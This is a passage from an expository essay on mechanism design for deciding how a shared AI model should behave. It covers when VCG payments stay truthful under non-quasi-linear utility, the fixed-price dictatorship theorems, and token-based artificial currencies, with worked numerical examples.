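Ma and colleagues identify the property that Ines's preferences lack, which they call being *parallel*. Let $u_x(z)$ be a person's utility from option $x$ when they pay $z$, and let $p_x$ be their willingness to pay for it. Preferences are parallel if

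$$u_x\big(z+p_x-p_y\big)=u_y(z)\qquad\text{for } 0\le z\le p_y$$

whenever the person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ when both are free. In other words, the extra amount that they would pay for $x$ over $y$ doesn't depend on the price of $y$. If we draw utility against payment, the curves for the different options are copies of each other, shifted sideways.

Ana's preferences are parallel even if a dollar matters twice as much to her, because it matters twice as much under every option. The curves don't have to be straight either. If a person's utility were the square root of the difference between their willingness to pay and the price, they would still rank the options by that difference. The value of a dollar can depend on how well off someone is overall, as long as it is the same under every option that leaves them equally well off.

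Ines would pay up to 2 dollars for option a if she could have option b for free. If b cost 10 dollars, she would choose a only if it cost less than 4.50 dollars, which is 5.50 less than b. No single number describes how much more she wants one than the other at every price, so she has no such number to report honestly.

When everyone's preferences are parallel, the operator can use willingness to pay in place of valuations. Ma and colleagues prove that the weighted VCG mechanism is then truthful. They also extend Roberts' theorem to this setting, for three or more options and any possible willingness to pay. A truthful, deterministic mechanism must maximize a weighted sum of people's willingness to pay plus a fixed term for each option if it can choose any option, never pays anyone, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than if they got their worst option for free.

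### How one exception can lead to dictatorship

The operator might try to help Ines by choosing whichever option is best for her at her prices. That gives another participant a reason to lie. Suppose the only other participant is Raj, who has ordinary quasi-linear utility and the same weight as Ines. Each cell lists the amounts for a, b and c, in that order.

| Raj's valuation | Prices to Ines | Her utility at those prices | Her best option |
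|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 10, 5, −2 | a |
| 5, 0, 10 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | b |

Between the two rows, Raj's value for b relative to a falls from −2 to −5, but the choice moves from a to b. This violates weak monotonicity, so no prices can make Raj report honestly. The operator can satisfy either Ines or Raj, but not both.

Ma and colleagues use a general version of this conflict to prove that one person must be a dictator under the following conditions:

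- There are at least three options.
- Each person might have parallel preferences with any willingness to pay for each option, apart from zero for the worst one.
- All but at most one of the participants might also have some preference that isn't parallel. One such possibility per person is enough.
- The mechanism is truthful and deterministic, and every option wins under some set of reports.
- The mechanism never pays anyone, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than with their worst option free.

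The result is a *fixed-price dictatorship*, in which one person chooses from a list of options whose prices nobody's report can change. If people may also stay silent and accept the others' choice without paying, the dictator can choose any option for free.

Dropping the last condition can sometimes help. If a person's preferences fail to be parallel only when an option costs less than 1 dollar, the operator can add a flat fee of 1 dollar to keep prices out of that range. The person may then end up worse off than if they had received their worst option for free.

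A second theorem rules out even this escape when preferences can vary more. Suppose each dollar a person pays lowers their utility from an option by one of two amounts. Any combination of amounts across the options is possible, and each option may have any value to the person when it is free. With three or more options, every truthful, deterministic mechanism that can select any of them is then a fixed-price dictatorship, even if it can charge fees or pay people. This holds even if the two amounts are as close as 1 and 1.001. It also holds if the amounts are the same for everyone and the operator knows them, as long as the operator doesn't know which amount applies to which option.

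An operator that could rely on at least two people to have parallel preferences could run VCG among them and ignore everyone else. But it would then have to ignore the people whose finances the decision might change, who probably have the most at stake.

With only two options, everyone's preferences count as parallel, because a person never has to pay for their worst option under these mechanisms. If the company offers Ines only a and c, she can honestly report 5 dollars for a, pay 4 for it and keep her utility of 2. The theorems still apply if a choice among three options is split into a series of choices between two, because the series as a whole is still a choice among three.

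### Charging the right amount when the curve is known

The theorems don't apply if the operator knows enough about how payments affect people. Wagner and Meir use this knowledge to repair VCG in their model of a public budget, where residents also choose the tax. The operator calculates each resident's VCG charge in units of benefit. It then finds the dollar payment that, after the tax, would reduce that resident's benefit by exactly that amount.

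In one example, paying $z$ dollars in total lowers a resident's utility by $\alpha\sqrt z$ units, where $\alpha$ measures how much money matters to that resident. Suppose the tax is 100 dollars and the VCG charge is 2 units. If $\alpha$ is 1, the resident's loss has to rise from 10 units to 12, which takes a total payment of 144 dollars, so the extra charge is 44 dollars. If $\alpha$ is 2, the extra charge is only 21 dollars.

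The operator learns $\alpha$ from the tax that each resident would choose. In the same example, a resident who wants a tax of 400 dollars has an $\alpha$ of 1, and a resident who wants 100 has an $\alpha$ of 2. But a resident may want low taxes because they are poor or because they don't care much about public services. The method can separate these reasons only by assuming that everyone cares equally about public services as a whole and that people differ in how they divide that concern among the services. It also assumes that the burden of paying follows the same curve for everyone, whichever services the budget supports, so the method wouldn't help Ines.

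A group of hospitals could use a similar method if they chose a model and a training budget together. Each hospital's preferred budget would show how it weighs money against better training, but a low budget could mean either that the hospital was poor or that it had little use for the model.

### Budgets, refusals and losses beyond price

Money can also distort reports when the options don't change anybody's income. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) points out that VCG's good properties depend critically on quasi-linear utility, and that people who borrow to pay don't have such utility. Suppose Ana has 4 dollars to spare and must borrow the rest at a steep rate, so each further dollar costs her 2. A is worth 10 dollars to her and B is worth 6, but she would pay at most 7 for A and 5 for B.

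If Ben and Chloe's totals for A, B and C are 5, 8 and 8, A costs Ana 3 dollars and B is free. If she reports 7 for A and 5 for B, she gets B, which is worth 6 to her. If she lowers her figure for B to 3, she gets A and comes out 7 ahead. She never has to borrow, but the cost of borrowing still affects the amounts she reports. Reporting 10 for A and 6 for B would also have worked here, but it is risky when prices are high. If the others' totals were 0, 0 and 8, she would get A for 8 dollars, which would really cost her 12.

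Some people won't put a price on an option. Wagner and Meir note that subtracting a payment from a benefit makes no sense if people don't judge the benefit in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to price better replies, and explained that the right price is the amount above which a labeler would rather keep the money and accept the worse reply. Someone who objects to an option on principle may have no such amount.

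Suppose Chloe thinks the assistant should never draft misleading messages to customers, while her colleagues would gain 50 dollars from allowing it. If she writes 0 because she won't put a price on honesty, the operator treats her as indifferent. If she writes a million, she blocks the messages but has to pay 50 dollars. The operator could remove the option from the list, but it can't let each person remove whatever they object to, since Ana could then remove B and C. The group needs another way to decide what belongs on the list, such as a vote, a professional code or the law.

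Moral concerns can distort the total even when people put a dollar value on them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences a particular method elicits from all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral concerns. Suppose Chloe cares about Ben's benefit as much as her own and adds his valuation to hers. She now reports 0, 9 and 13 dollars, the totals become 10, 20 and 21, and C beats B. Her report is honest, but the total counts Ben's benefit twice. The operator could ask people to leave out their concern for others, but VCG gives them no reason to comply.

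In extreme cases, no payment a person can make would offset the difference between two options. Ma and colleagues assume that a large enough payment would make any option worse for a person than getting their worst option for free. That assumption fails if a hospital is choosing rules for an AI system that allocates treatment, and one rule would deny a patient the care she needs to survive. She would give up everything she owns to stop that rule, so the value she reports measures her savings. A patient with 2,000 dollars then has a hundredth of the influence of one with 200,000 dollars, although both have their lives at stake.

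The charge also doesn't discourage her from exaggerating. If she can't pay more than 2,000 dollars however large the charge is, she may as well report a million. If another patient needs the opposite rule, he can report two million, and the reports are as useless as they would be without payments.

### How far small stakes help

Most decisions about an assistant, however, involve only small payments. Paying 4 dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to someone with a steady income. Dworczak and colleagues defend quasi-linear utility on these grounds, as an approximation for markets too small to change people's wealth. Wagner and Meir also prove that the payments in their budgeting model become negligible in large populations, under some further assumptions.

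Small charges also limit what people can gain by lying. Suppose the value of a dollar to Ines varies by at most 5 per cent either way from one option to another, and none of her prices exceeds 20 dollars. If she reports what each option would be worth to her if it were free, the mechanism's estimate of her net benefit from any option is off by at most 1 dollar, so no lie can gain her more than 2 dollars. The dictatorship theorems still apply however small the variation is, but they cover only mechanisms in which honesty is always exactly the best choice, so an operator that can tolerate gains of up to 2 dollars doesn't have to make anyone a dictator.

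This argument assumes that charges are small, but a decision with large consequences for others can lead to large charges. Small charges also don't solve the first problem. If a dollar matters twice as much to Ana as it does to others, so does a cent, and her preferences get half as much weight as theirs in every decision.

Firms fit the theory better than individuals do. A hospital with access to credit can treat a bill for its influence on a model like any other expense. But the employee who fills in the hospital's report may not share its interest in saving money. Suppose a manager has 13 dollars to spend on the shared assistant and loses whatever is left over. If the manager were in Ana's position and faced prices of 13, 4 and 0 dollars, they would exaggerate to get A, because they couldn't keep the 9 dollars saved by choosing B. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) studies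 participants like this manager, for whom VCG's usual guarantee doesn't hold. A provider could reduce the problem by letting departments keep what they don't spend.

### Token budgets

Giving everyone the same number of tokens would stop Ana's income from limiting her influence. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) reports that such artificial currencies have been used to assign university courses, supply food banks and share cloud computers. When money matters more to some participants than to others, the best mechanism may well include tools other than prices, according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

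Tokens don't restore quasi-linear utility, however. Ana can spend a leftover dollar on lunch, but she can use a leftover token only to influence later decisions. If the colleagues make only one decision, leftover tokens are worthless, so each of them will spend as many as it takes to get the best option they can. Nobody gives up anything of value, so this is a mechanism without payments, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

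*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) uses credits of this kind, which buyers spread over several items and can't save, exchange or transfer. Its guarantee therefore holds only in equilibrium, where each buyer's bids are a good response to the others' bids.

Tokens work more like money when a group makes many decisions, because a token that Ana saves today can help her next week. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general recipe for goods that a group shares over many rounds:

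1. Give each person a budget of tokens in proportion to the number of rounds.
2. In each round, run a mechanism designed for money, but charge people in tokens.
3. Once someone's balance falls below the most that the mechanism could charge them in one round, treat all their later reports as zero.

The last step needs a limit on charges, which VCG doesn't have. Ana's price for A rises without limit as Ben and Chloe report higher values for C, so the operator would have to cap reports or use another mechanism.

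*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* presents two ways to convert any one-off mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses tokens. With both, the gain from lying and the loss in performance shrink towards zero over time. Honesty is only approximately best because the value of a token keeps changing. Someone with plenty of tokens and three decisions left has no reason to save them, while someone who is running out may spend few tokens on a decision that matters to them.

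Setting the budgets is also difficult. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) explains that the usual method bases each person's budget on what they can expect to pay over the whole period, which depends on how everyone's valuations are distributed. The paper proposes auditing people's claims afterwards, which wouldn't work for matters of taste. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* describes later work that guarantees individuals a certain level of performance without knowing the distribution of valuations.

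A *karma economy* avoids a final round by redistributing the tokens that people spend. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes one in which the highest bidders get each resource and the average balance stays constant, so the system can run indefinitely. Participants still have to judge what a token will be worth later. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) studies how they might learn to bid without knowing their own future needs. In a small group, redistribution also has the same problem as sharing out VCG payments, though in a group of a thousand each person's share would be too small to matter.

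Giving everyone an equal budget of tokens avoids assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, but it assumes that a token is. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about ten decisions, and winning each one is worth 10 units to Ana but only 1 to Ben. With equal budgets, each might win five, for a total of 55 units. Letting Ana win every time would produce 100. Tokens show which decisions matter most to each person, but not who cares more overall. A user who depends on the assistant because of a disability would get the same budget as someone who rarely opens it, unless the operator already knew about the difference.

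Tokens therefore suit a group like Ana, Ben and Chloe if they use the assistant every day for different kinds of work and can trade influence over one task for influence over another. Hospitals that fine-tune a model only once would still need to give up something they value outside the mechanism.
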